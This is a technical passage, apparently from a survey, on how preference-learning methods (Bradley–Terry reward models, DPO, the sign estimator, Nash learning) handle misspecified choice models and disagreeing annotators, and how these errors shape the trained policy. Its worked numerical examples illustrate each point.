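*Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) proves that, with elliptical features, the average product of outcome and features equals $\lambda\Sigma\eta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\lambda$ is positive. Minimizing the squared loss multiplies this by the inverse of $\Sigma$ and gives $\lambda\eta$, which has the same direction as $\eta$. *Robust Inference for Univariate Proportional Hazards Frailty Regression Models* uses the condition on the mean in survival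 analysis to recover the direction of the effects when the assumed distribution of unobserved risk is wrong.

Text features often have distributions that are far from elliptical. Many are yes-or-no properties, such as whether an answer contains code, and developers sometimes build pairs that differ in only one respect. Suppose accuracy has a true weight of 4 and brevity a true weight of 2, 10% of choices are random, and each pair differs by one unit of accuracy or one unit of brevity, but not both. The logistic loss then fits weights of 2.65 and 1.68, a ratio of 1.58 instead of the true 2. As a result, the fitted model scores 1.8 extra units of brevity above one extra unit of accuracy, by 3.02 to 2.65, although the true scores favour accuracy by 4 to 3.6.

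The data often contain enough information to avoid such mistakes. Kallus proves that if the comparisons are varied enough, with at least three responses per prompt, the choice probabilities determine the scores up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt, even when the link is unknown. This is because the score gap between responses A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The only way to transform every gap by the same rule and preserve these sums is to multiply by a constant. Methods that learn the link use this information, unlike losses that fix the link in advance.

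All of this assumes that the features are fixed. In most reward models, training also changes the features. The theorem then does not apply directly, because there is no single weight vector whose direction could be preserved.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers need not worry much about the link function, because a reward model's purpose is to identify good responses, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that equally well. They call this property order consistency and show that the Bradley–Terry loss is only one way to get it. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it will win its comparison, then use the classifier's output as the score. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs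 with six base models and two datasets, and present classifiers as an effective and more flexible alternative.

In the running example, the classifier would learn the average win rates, so it too puts B first. It also has a disadvantage when comparison counts are unequal. Because it takes one response at a time, it cannot adjust for the strength of the opponents, unlike a Bradley–Terry fit.

Sun and colleagues assume, as in the random-utility derivation, that the noise in annotators' choices follows the same distribution for every pair, and recovering the correct order depends on this assumption. Under the first explanation of the running example, the noise is about eleven times as wide when A is in the pair as when annotators compare B with C, and the logistic loss gets the order wrong even though a true order exists. Replacing logistic noise with Gaussian noise in every pair would not affect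 the order, because that changes only the link.

Scores that rank responses perfectly may still not be enough, depending on how the developer uses them. If she generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, an increasing transformation of the scores does not affect her choice. If she trains a policy with a KL penalty, the same transformation can change the policy substantially. For example, cubing scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives 8, 1 and 0, which preserves the order. But with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the first response goes from being 2.7 times as probable as the second to being about 1,100 times as probable. Changing $\beta$ cannot undo this, because the gap between the top two scores used to equal the gap between the bottom two and is now seven times as large. Kallus shows that a policy with a fixed KL budget stays the same if a constant is added to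 all scores for a prompt, or if every score is multiplied by the same positive number.

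## When annotators disagree, what a pooled loss averages

The people who contribute to a preference dataset often want different things from an answer. Their votes depend on facts that the dataset leaves out, such as who voted and what they needed the answer for. Siththaranjan and colleagues call these facts hidden context. The usual loss ignores them and fits one set of scores to everyone's votes. *PEBS* (2026) points out that these scores may not describe any actual annotator.

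Even if each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled votes generally do not. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of annotators and has utilities $u_g$. The pooled choice probability is

$$p(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_g w_g\,\sigma\big(u_g(i)-u_g(j)\big).$$

Within each group, the log-odds of preferring response A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C. Pooling averages the groups' probabilities, not their log-odds. Because the logistic function is nonlinear, the pooled log-odds usually don't add up this way.

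*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this with two equally sized groups whose utilities for three responses are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. The third response beats the first 91.7% of the time, while the other two pairs imply 91.9%, a misfit too small to notice. The misfit is large for the disagreeing population behind A, B and C, a more extreme mixture in which people hold opposing rankings and never choose at random.

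### A mild majority and a strong minority

Pooling can do serious harm even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from a response, compared with some alternative, and 30% lose 5. The average utility is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.8$, so on average people are better off without the response. But it wins a share of the votes equal to

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-5) = 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 \approx 0.514.$$

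The logistic loss fits this share exactly, with a score of about +0.06. With only two responses, no test could reveal a problem.

A person in the majority picks the response 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above an even split, while a person in the minority picks it 0.7% of the time, about 49 points below. The person in the minority moves the vote about twice as far, although she has five times as much at stake. Even if she stood to lose 500 instead of 5, the fitted score would still be positive, because she cannot reject the response more than 100% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the fitted score has the wrong sign whenever the minority's loss $M$ is at least 3 and the majority's share is between 70% and $1-1/M$.

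Changing the loss cannot solve this. If everyone gained 0.055 from the response, it would win the same 51.4% of votes, and the average utility would be positive. Anonymous votes therefore cannot distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an early version of this impossibility. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extended it to annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Shirali and colleagues proved it for any continuous choice model and any number of responses.

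### Average utility, majority preference or win rate

A developer has to decide what the scores should measure before choosing a loss. Liu and colleagues list this as an open statistical question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for design choices such as whether to preserve disagreement or average it out.

The best-known argument for average utility is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

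Shirali and colleagues add the statistical argument that votes determine each person's utilities only up to a constant, so adding a constant to one person's utilities should not change the group's ranking. Under mild conditions, only ranking by a weighted sum of utilities meets this requirement. For example, suppose X is worth 3 to one person and 0 to another, while Y is worth 1 to both. Ranking the options by the worst-off person's utility puts Y first. Adding 5 to both of the second person's utilities changes none of her choices, but it puts X first.

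Both arguments are incomplete. Harsanyi's theorem concerns choices between gambles, as Aouad and colleagues acknowledge, but annotators choose between fixed answers. The Bradley–Terry model measures each person's utilities relative to the noise in her own choices, so an annotator who never contradicts herself gets large utilities even if she cares little about the outcome.

Majority preference can be defined without comparing how strongly different people feel, and it does not depend on how often annotators see each pair. Its main drawbacks are that majorities can form a cycle and that people with a trivial preference can outvote people with a serious one. The majority of votes can also differ from the majority of people. If 60% of people prefer a response by 0.1 and 40% dislike it by 5, it gets only 32% of the votes.

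Average win rate always produces a ranking, because each response gets a single number. It favours responses that few people rank last, such as B in the disagreeing population, which is a reasonable aim for an assistant that everyone must share. But a response's win rate depends on which alternatives it is compared with, and it gives too little weight to extreme utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among the alternatives, so a disastrous answer counts as just a low-ranked one.

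Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths. A third of users value long summaries at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value medium at 1 and the other two lengths at 0. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium, but medium has the highest average win rate, at 50.3% against 49.8% for each of the other two. DPO would therefore slightly favour medium.

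To see how often the alternatives matter, the same researchers took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and estimated each group's utilities from its answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the win-rate ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These counts come from fitted utilities rather than observed comparisons, but they suggest the problem is fairly common.

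| Target | 70/30 example | A, B, C | Learnable from anonymous votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | reject | undetermined | no, without further assumptions |
| Majority preference | accept | A first | yes |
| Average win rate | accept | B first | yes, for a chosen comparison distribution |

### How the logistic loss weights people

Aouad and colleagues work out what the logistic loss averages when each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses' features, and let a person with weights $\eta$ have the utility gap $\eta^\top z$. Assume that $z$ is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

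$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\hat\eta^\top z)\,z\big] = \mathbb{E}_\eta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\eta^\top z)\,z\big],$$

where $\hat\eta$ are the fitted weights. Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts applied to the normal density, states that $\mathbb{E}[f(z)\,z] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(z)]$. The gradient of $\sigma(\eta^\top z)$ is $\sigma'(\eta^\top z)\,\eta$. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

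$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma'(\hat\eta^\top z)\big]\,\hat\eta = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[w(\eta)\,\eta\big], \qquad w(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma'(\eta^\top z)\big].$$

The factor in front of $\hat\eta$ is positive, so the fitted weights point in the same direction as an average of people's weights, with each person weighted by $w(\eta)$. Since $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is the variance of a yes-or-no choice, $w(\eta)$ is the average variance of that person's choices. Someone who chooses almost at random has a $w$ close to the maximum of 0.25, while someone with strong preferences, whose choices are nearly certain, has a $w$ close to zero and so counts least per unit of utility.

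We can apply the formula to the 70/30 population with a single feature of variance 1. The majority gives this feature a weight of 1, and the minority gives it a weight of −5. The values of $w$ are 0.207 for the majority and 0.075 for the minority, so the weighted average is $0.7 \times 0.207 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.075 \times 5$, or about +0.03, while the plain average is −0.8.

People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, contrary to Aouad and colleagues' further conclusion that they are ignored in the limit. A person's influence is $w(\eta)\,\eta$, and $w$ shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of her preferences, so her influence levels off above zero. In the one-feature example it levels off at about 0.40, compared with 0.21 for someone with a weight of 1. People therefore still benefit from choosing more decisively than they feel, and *Algorithmic Impact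 Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves in a related model that exaggerating one's preferences always increases one's benefit from pooled training.

Normally distributed features guaranteed the right direction when only the link was wrong, but that result assumed that all annotators shared the same weights. Suppose instead that half the annotators weight two features by 2 and −1, and the other half by 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0. With independent standard normal features, the logistic loss gives the second feature 23% as much weight as the first, so the fitted direction is 13° away from that of the average weights. This happens because the annotators who like the second feature have weaker preferences, and the loss counts those annotators more.

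### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which replaces the logistic loss with the 0–1 loss and so chooses the scores that predict the most votes correctly. It can recover the average-utility order from anonymous votes if people's opinions are spread symmetrically around the average.

Let $t$ be the average utility gap between two responses and $e$ the amount by which a random person's gap differs from it. The assumption is that $e$ and $-e$ have the same distribution. The pooled probability of choosing the first response is

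$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\sigma(t+e)\big],$$

which increases with $t$. At $t=0$, symmetry gives $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(e)] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(-e)] = 1-\mathbb{E}[\sigma(e)]$, so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. The first response therefore wins more than half the votes exactly when its average utility is higher. This holds for every pair, so the average utilities themselves get every majority right, and any other scores that minimise the 0–1 loss must agree with them on essentially every pair that annotators compare.

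So under symmetry, majority preference and average utility rank the options in the same order. If symmetry holds for the people who voted on A, B and C, then A has the highest average utility, but the logistic loss ranks it second. Symmetry holds for the normally distributed weights common in economic models of choice, and for the two-feature example above, where the sign estimator recovers the right direction.

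It does not hold for the 70/30 population. The majority's gap is 1.8 above the average and the minority's is 4.2 below it, and no group is 1.8 below or 4.2 above to balance them. The response wins 51.4% of the votes, so the sign estimator also gives it a positive score. A developer who suspects that a few people care far more than the rest therefore can't rely on the sign estimator to detect them.

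The sign estimator also needs more data. With linear scores, its angular error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of votes. Estimators based on smooth losses usually converge to their own limits faster, at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many votes with the sign estimator, compared with four times as many with a smooth loss. The rate is slower because turning the weights by a small angle $\alpha$ changes the predictions for only a fraction of pairs proportional to $\alpha$, all of them near-ties. The expected loss therefore rises by only about $\alpha^2$, while the sampling noise in that difference is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. The two are equal when $\alpha$ is about $n^{-1/3}$.

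Minimising the 0–1 loss exactly is also computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues replace the step with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training. A convex replacement such as the logistic loss would bring back the original bias.

They tested the method on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear utility function to each persona, treated these functions as the truth and simulated votes from them. The logistic loss gave weights 63° away from the true average, and the sign estimator reduced this to 41°. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. A method that sorted annotators into two groups using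 their identities beat the logistic loss but not the sign estimator.

These results are encouraging because nothing in the setup forced opinions to be symmetric. However, the personas' preferences came from a language model and differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. When the researchers increased the variance of the personas' utilities twelvefold, disagreement rose to 18.2% for the logistic loss and 11.2% for the sign estimator.

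### How much average utility pooling can cost

Without symmetry, a developer can still ask how bad the result could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, over populations, of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more decisive choices.

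The 70/30 example fits this scale with $\kappa = 5$. The majority values the response at 0.2 and the alternative at 0, while the minority values the response at 0 and the alternative at 1. The average value is 0.14 for the response and 0.30 for the alternative, so accepting the response reduces average value by a factor of 2.1.

If each person casts one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

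$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.5 at $\kappa=5$. In the population that proves this, a small share $q$ of people value one special response at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at a tiny $\varepsilon$. Choose $\varepsilon$ so that every vote splits evenly:

$$q\big(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big) = (1-q)\big(\sigma(\kappa\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\big) \approx (1-q)\,\frac{\kappa\varepsilon}{4}.$$

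The special response has average utility $q$, each of the others has $(1-q)\varepsilon$, and the ratio of the two is $D$. All the votes look like coin tosses, so with many responses, any method almost always misses the special one.

The logistic loss ranks responses by average win rate when both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. This ranking has a distortion of at most $D^2$, or 6.4 at $\kappa=5$. Its worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as $\kappa$, about twice the unavoidable amount. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half its comparisons against any other allowed policy, achieves a distortion of exactly $D$.

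The gap widens when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The distortion of the logistic loss can then grow exponentially with $\kappa$, while that of Nash learning stays at $D$. In the example showing this, annotators mostly compare two responses with a popular third one that the policy is hardly allowed to produce. The fitted order of the first two therefore reflects how each does against the third, even though that is irrelevant to choosing between them. If developers can correlate the responses in a pair instead of drawing them independently, the distortion has no limit.

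These bounds describe worst cases, and a ratio of utilities also depends on where zero lies, which cannot be determined from the votes. They are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting the loss on a particular dataset.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

We can also judge a pooled loss by whether its ranking satisfies basic principles from voting theory. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) consider two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the ranking places it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that the model can express, the loss produces that ranking. With unrestricted scores, the logistic loss still fails pairwise majority consistency on A, B and C, but it satisfies Pareto optimality when the counts are equal, because a unanimously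 preferred response also has the higher average win rate.

Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are linear in fixed features, essentially every convex loss in use, including the logistic and hinge losses, fails both principles. In one instance of their construction, three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. A majority of 60% of people give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and the other 40% give them −1 and 0. The copy of the third response has slightly less of the first feature than the original, and more of the second by half that amount. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority because they value the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first.

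The logistic loss still ranks the original higher. Its fitted weights are about 0.27 and 0, because the fit depends mainly on the votes between responses that differ a lot. The unanimous votes are between two nearly identical responses, whose scores can barely differ under any reasonable weights, so ranking this pair wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

A loss that penalises disagreement with the majority, instead of with each vote, restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues satisfy both with a rule that gives each response a point for every other response it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most points that linear scores can place there without overruling any unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) later satisfy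 both principles by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that produced fewer axiom violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preferences.

It is unclear how often trained reward models contradict unanimous preferences. The construction depends on fixed features and near-copies, and a network that learns its own features might separate the copies.

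### Richer features and disagreement

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens as a reward model's features become richer. A reward model must give the same score to two responses with identical features. Let $p$ be the true pooled probability for a pair, $q$ the fitted one, and $\tilde p$ the average of $p$ over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

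$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single set of scores. The table shows both parts, in nats, for A, B and C with equal counts and the best possible scores.

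| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.131 | 0 | 0.131 |
| A from the other two | 0.124 | 0 | 0.124 |
| C from the other two | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 |
| All three | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

A larger network can remove the embedding loss, but it also separates more responses, so more of the conflicts among preferences affect the fit.

Dong and colleagues go further and argue that features can be too rich, so that the total loss is lowest for a feature set of intermediate size. This cannot be true of the best achievable loss, because a model can always give extra features zero weight. In their own example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. The total loss is 0.057 nats whether the features distinguish none, some or all of the responses, and only the split between its two parts changes.

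Their lower bounds also require that no fitted probability be further from one half than the averaged true probability. The best scores for A, B and C violate this condition because they give A a 72% chance of beating C, when the true figure is 60%. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and votes on chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. This is a useful warning for fitting in practice, but it probably reflects limited data or imperfect training more than a law about representations.

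### What annotator identities would add

Linking two votes to the same person, even an unnamed one, provides information that anonymous votes don't. In the 70/30 population, two independent votes by one person on the same pair would both favour the response 37% of the time, compared with 26% if everyone had the same utilities. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, and they add a correction for this variance to the DPO loss. The correction brought DPO closer to the best policy in their simulations, but it does not fix the 70/30 example, because the variance does not show which side holds the strong opinions. The uncorrected score is 0.06, and the nearest solution with the correction is about 0.10, which is further from −0.8.

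Collecting votes from every type of person on every pair makes it possible to recover the average. Suppose a panel has seven people from the mild majority and three from the strong minority. If all ten agree, the odds that they favour the response are $e^{7 \times 1 - 3 \times 5} = e^{-8}$. Dividing the log-odds by ten gives exactly the panel's average, −0.8. Shirali and colleagues use this to construct a consistent loss for DPO that trains only on unanimous panels.

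This is extremely inefficient, since only about one such panel in 10,000 would be unanimous. They also prove that with more than three types of people, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard every pair on which the types disagree. When they trained Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, they redrew the three votes on each pair until all three matched, so each label used more votes than in the ordinary dataset.

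A less demanding method is to fit a separate reward model for each type of person, average their scores and label the data with the average. In the 70/30 example, the two models would give +1 and −5, and the average would be right. The method requires enough votes from each type and a way to tell which annotators belong to it. When there are few votes per person, *PEBS* recommends partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group's, but less strongly as evidence accumulates.

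Most of these methods are unavailable to anyone working with published data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets do not release annotator identities. MultiPref includes them, but HelpSteer2 does not, so the study had to use each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for the annotator.

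## From fitted scores to a trained policy

Uneven comparison counts, a wrong link function and pooled annotators can all distort the fitted scores, but these errors affect users only through the policy's responses. Some errors leave the policy unchanged, some have the same effect as changing the KL penalty, and some shift probability to the wrong responses. DPO can add another error because it can learn only rewards that its policy can express.

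### Shift, scale and shape

The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so for any two responses to a prompt

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Only the score gap appears on the right, so the constant that comparisons cannot determine has no effect on the policy.

Multiplying every score by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. In the earlier example with 10% random answers, the logistic loss turned true scores of 4, 2 and 0 into 3.05, 1.53 and 0. This is almost a pure rescaling, so the policy is nearly the same as one trained with the true scores and a $\beta$ about 31% larger. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trying several values would correct this error without being aware of it.

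Tuning $\beta$ works only if the factor is the same for every prompt. Bradley–Terry scores measure utility relative to the noise in people's choices. If annotators are twice as consistent about arithmetic as about poetry, the same difference in value produces a score gap twice as large for arithmetic, so no single $\beta$ is right for both. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 between two poems raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse by a factor of 2.7, while the equally valuable improvement in arithmetic has a gap of 2 and a factor of 7.4.

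A change of shape, which alters the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, can harm the trained policy even on one prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, where two responses beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Most people would see little difference between the two responses. But their Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.3, so with $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the odds of producing the second rather than the first by about 10.

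Wang and colleagues suggest a different goal, sampling from the reference policy conditional on the response being "good", meaning that people would prefer it to the reference answer. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each response's probability by its chance of being good. The reward to train on is then the logarithm of that chance, $\log\sigma(r(y)-r(y_{\mathrm{ref}}))$, and the factor of 10 falls to 1.01. The formula includes the reference answer's score because a constant no longer cancels once the scores pass through a nonlinear function. In their experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates for the same KL divergence from the starting policy.

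*InfAlign* (2024) goes further and replaces each score with its quantile among the reference policy's responses. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the quantiles unchanged, so a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which Sun and colleagues argue is all it should have to do. But the policy no longer distinguishes a prompt where the best response is slightly better than the rest from one where it is far better.

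### The value lost to a score error

Call the expected true reward minus the KL penalty the value of a policy, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest value. The algebra that gave the closed-form solution also shows how much value any other policy $\hat\pi$ loses:

$$\text{value lost} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves the version for multi-step decisions, where the divergences at each step add up.

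Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy trained on fitted scores, and let $e(y)$ be the fitted score minus the true one. For small errors, the value lost is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[e(y)\big]}{2\beta}.$$

A constant error has no variance and causes no loss. Halving every error cuts the loss to about a quarter, and halving $\beta$ doubles it. If every error lies within $\varepsilon$ of some common constant, the loss is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, even when the errors are large.

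We can apply this to A, B and C under the explanation that some pairs are harder to compare. The true utilities are then 2, 1 and 0, and equal comparison counts give fitted scores of 0.96, 1.25 and 0. The table shows the policies for $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy.

| Scores used | A | B | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Fitted | 37% | 49% | 14% | 1.12 |
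| True utilities | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.31 |

Training on the fitted scores still helps because it makes the bad response C rarer, but it achieves a gain of only 0.12 out of a possible 0.31. The exact shortfall is 0.19, compared with 0.17 under the approximation.

The approximation can fail badly for rare responses. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output and is no better than the others, but the reward model overrates it by 8. It adds little variance under $\pi^*$, and the approximate loss is 0.03. With $\beta = 1$, however, the tilt multiplies its odds by almost 3,000, so it makes up 75% of the trained policy's output, and the actual loss is 4.6. A preference dataset might contain no comparison involving such a response, and then the training loss would not reflect the error.

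Reward-model training followed by reinforcement learning (two-stage training, from here on) and DPO end at the same policy for A, B and C if neither the reward model nor the policy is restricted, because DPO's implicit scores minimise the same loss over the same set of scores. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one best policy for any table of choice probabilities, as long as the policy can take any form and every response can appear in the comparisons. So a wrong choice model does not by itself favour either method. The two methods lead to different policies when the networks cannot express everything they need to.

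### DPO as a projection

A policy with limited parameters can express only a limited set of rewards through DPO's implicit scores. Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as projecting the true reward onto that set, assuming that people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that votes are unlimited. The projection minimises the same count-weighted KL divergence as any other Bradley–Terry fit, so its result depends on the comparison counts when the true reward lies outside the set.

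Their example from the start shows how bad the trained policy can be. It has three responses, D, E and F, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward gives 1, 2 and 0 and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy gives D, E and F probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Its implicit scores are therefore $s$, $-s$ and 0, with $s=\beta\theta$.

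To find which way DPO moves, we can calculate the slope of the loss at $s=0$, where the model predicts 50% for every pair. Raising $s$ by one unit widens the gap of D over E by 2 and that of D over F by 1, and it narrows the gap of E over F by 1. The true probabilities for these pairs are 0.269, 0.731 and 0.881. If $n_{DE}$ is the number of comparisons between D and E, and likewise for the other pairs, the slope is

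$$2n_{DE}(0.5-0.269) + n_{DF}(0.5-0.731) - n_{EF}(0.5-0.881).$$

This is negative, so that DPO chooses a positive $\theta$ and ranks D above E, exactly when

$$n_{DF} > 2\,n_{DE} + 1.65\,n_{EF}.$$

Having four times as many D–F comparisons as comparisons of each of the other two pairs is enough, even if all the votes are sound and each pair has millions of them.

The same counts also push the expected reward below its starting value. Under the uniform policy it is 1. For a general $\theta$ it is

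$$\frac{e^{\theta}+2e^{-\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}},$$

which is less than 1 exactly when $\theta$ is positive. At $\theta=0.5$ it is 0.88. With $\beta=1$, DPO reaches that value when there are about 13 times as many D–F comparisons as of each other pair.

| Training, with $\beta=1$ | $\theta$ | D | E | F | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
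| DPO, ten times as many D–F | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, 13 times as many D–F | 0.50 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| Two-stage, exact rewards | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

Gopalan and colleagues ran DPO and IPO with ten times as many D–F comparisons. IPO also reversed the preference, but its expected reward fell only to 0.97. Changing the loss on each record does not give the policy any more freedom.

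Gopalan (2025) said in a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, that there is no general way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad. The inequality above predicts the outcome for three responses, but using it requires knowing the true rewards.

### Separate limits for the reward model and the policy

Two-stage training does better in the last row of the table because its reward model isn't limited to the policy's single parameter. The reward model can learn all three rewards exactly, and the second stage then finds the best policy that parameter allows. If the reward model could express only $s$, $-s$ and 0, it would make the same projection as DPO, and both methods would produce the same policy.

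With exact rewards, two-stage training cannot reduce expected reward below that of the starting policy. The starting policy has zero KL penalty, so its value equals its expected reward. The trained policy's value is at least that high, and its expected reward is no lower than its value because the penalty is never negative.

But the guarantee covers only the reward that the policy trains on. Suppose the policy again gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and their true utilities are still 2, 1 and 0. Even an unrestricted reward model, trained on equal counts, ranks B above A. With $\beta=1$, two-stage training then moves the policy to $\theta=-0.23$, and expected utility falls from 1 to 0.93. DPO also lowers $\theta$, but only to $-0.13$, which gives an expected utility of 0.96. Two-stage training does more damage here because it optimizes the policy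 more closely for the wrong scores.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which route produces the better policy when either network is limited. They too assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, so "misspecified" in their results refers to the networks, not to human choice. They assume unlimited data and measure each policy by its value under the true reward.

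| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Both reach it | DPO reaches it, two-stage may not |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage gets the best available, DPO may not | Either can win |

In the bottom right cell, the routes tie if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards. Each route produces the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so the routes differ only in how good their learned rewards are.

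Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons between responses sampled from the current policy and so changes the weights in the projection. For D, E and F, sampling from the uniform starting policy would give equal counts and avoid the initial reversal. When the two networks have the same limits, online DPO can beat both other methods. When only the policy is limited, in some cases it does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to the true value.

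These predictions were tested on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. With half of the policy's layers frozen, two-stage training given the true reward did better than online DPO. Online DPO did better when the whole policy could be trained but the reward model could adjust only its last block and output layer. These small experiments with a known true reward are a fair test of the theory, but they don't show which case a real developer is in.

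One might expect the policy to have the advantage in practice, since it is often the larger network. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of 6 billion. But the policy also has the harder job. A reward model judges a finished response, whereas a policy writes one token at a time and has to favour tokens that are likely to lead to good endings. For the optimal policy, the worth of a partial response $y_{\le t}$ is

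$$q(y_{\le t}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the ways in which the reference policy would finish it. Even a simple reward can make this function complicated, because it depends on everything the reference policy might write next.

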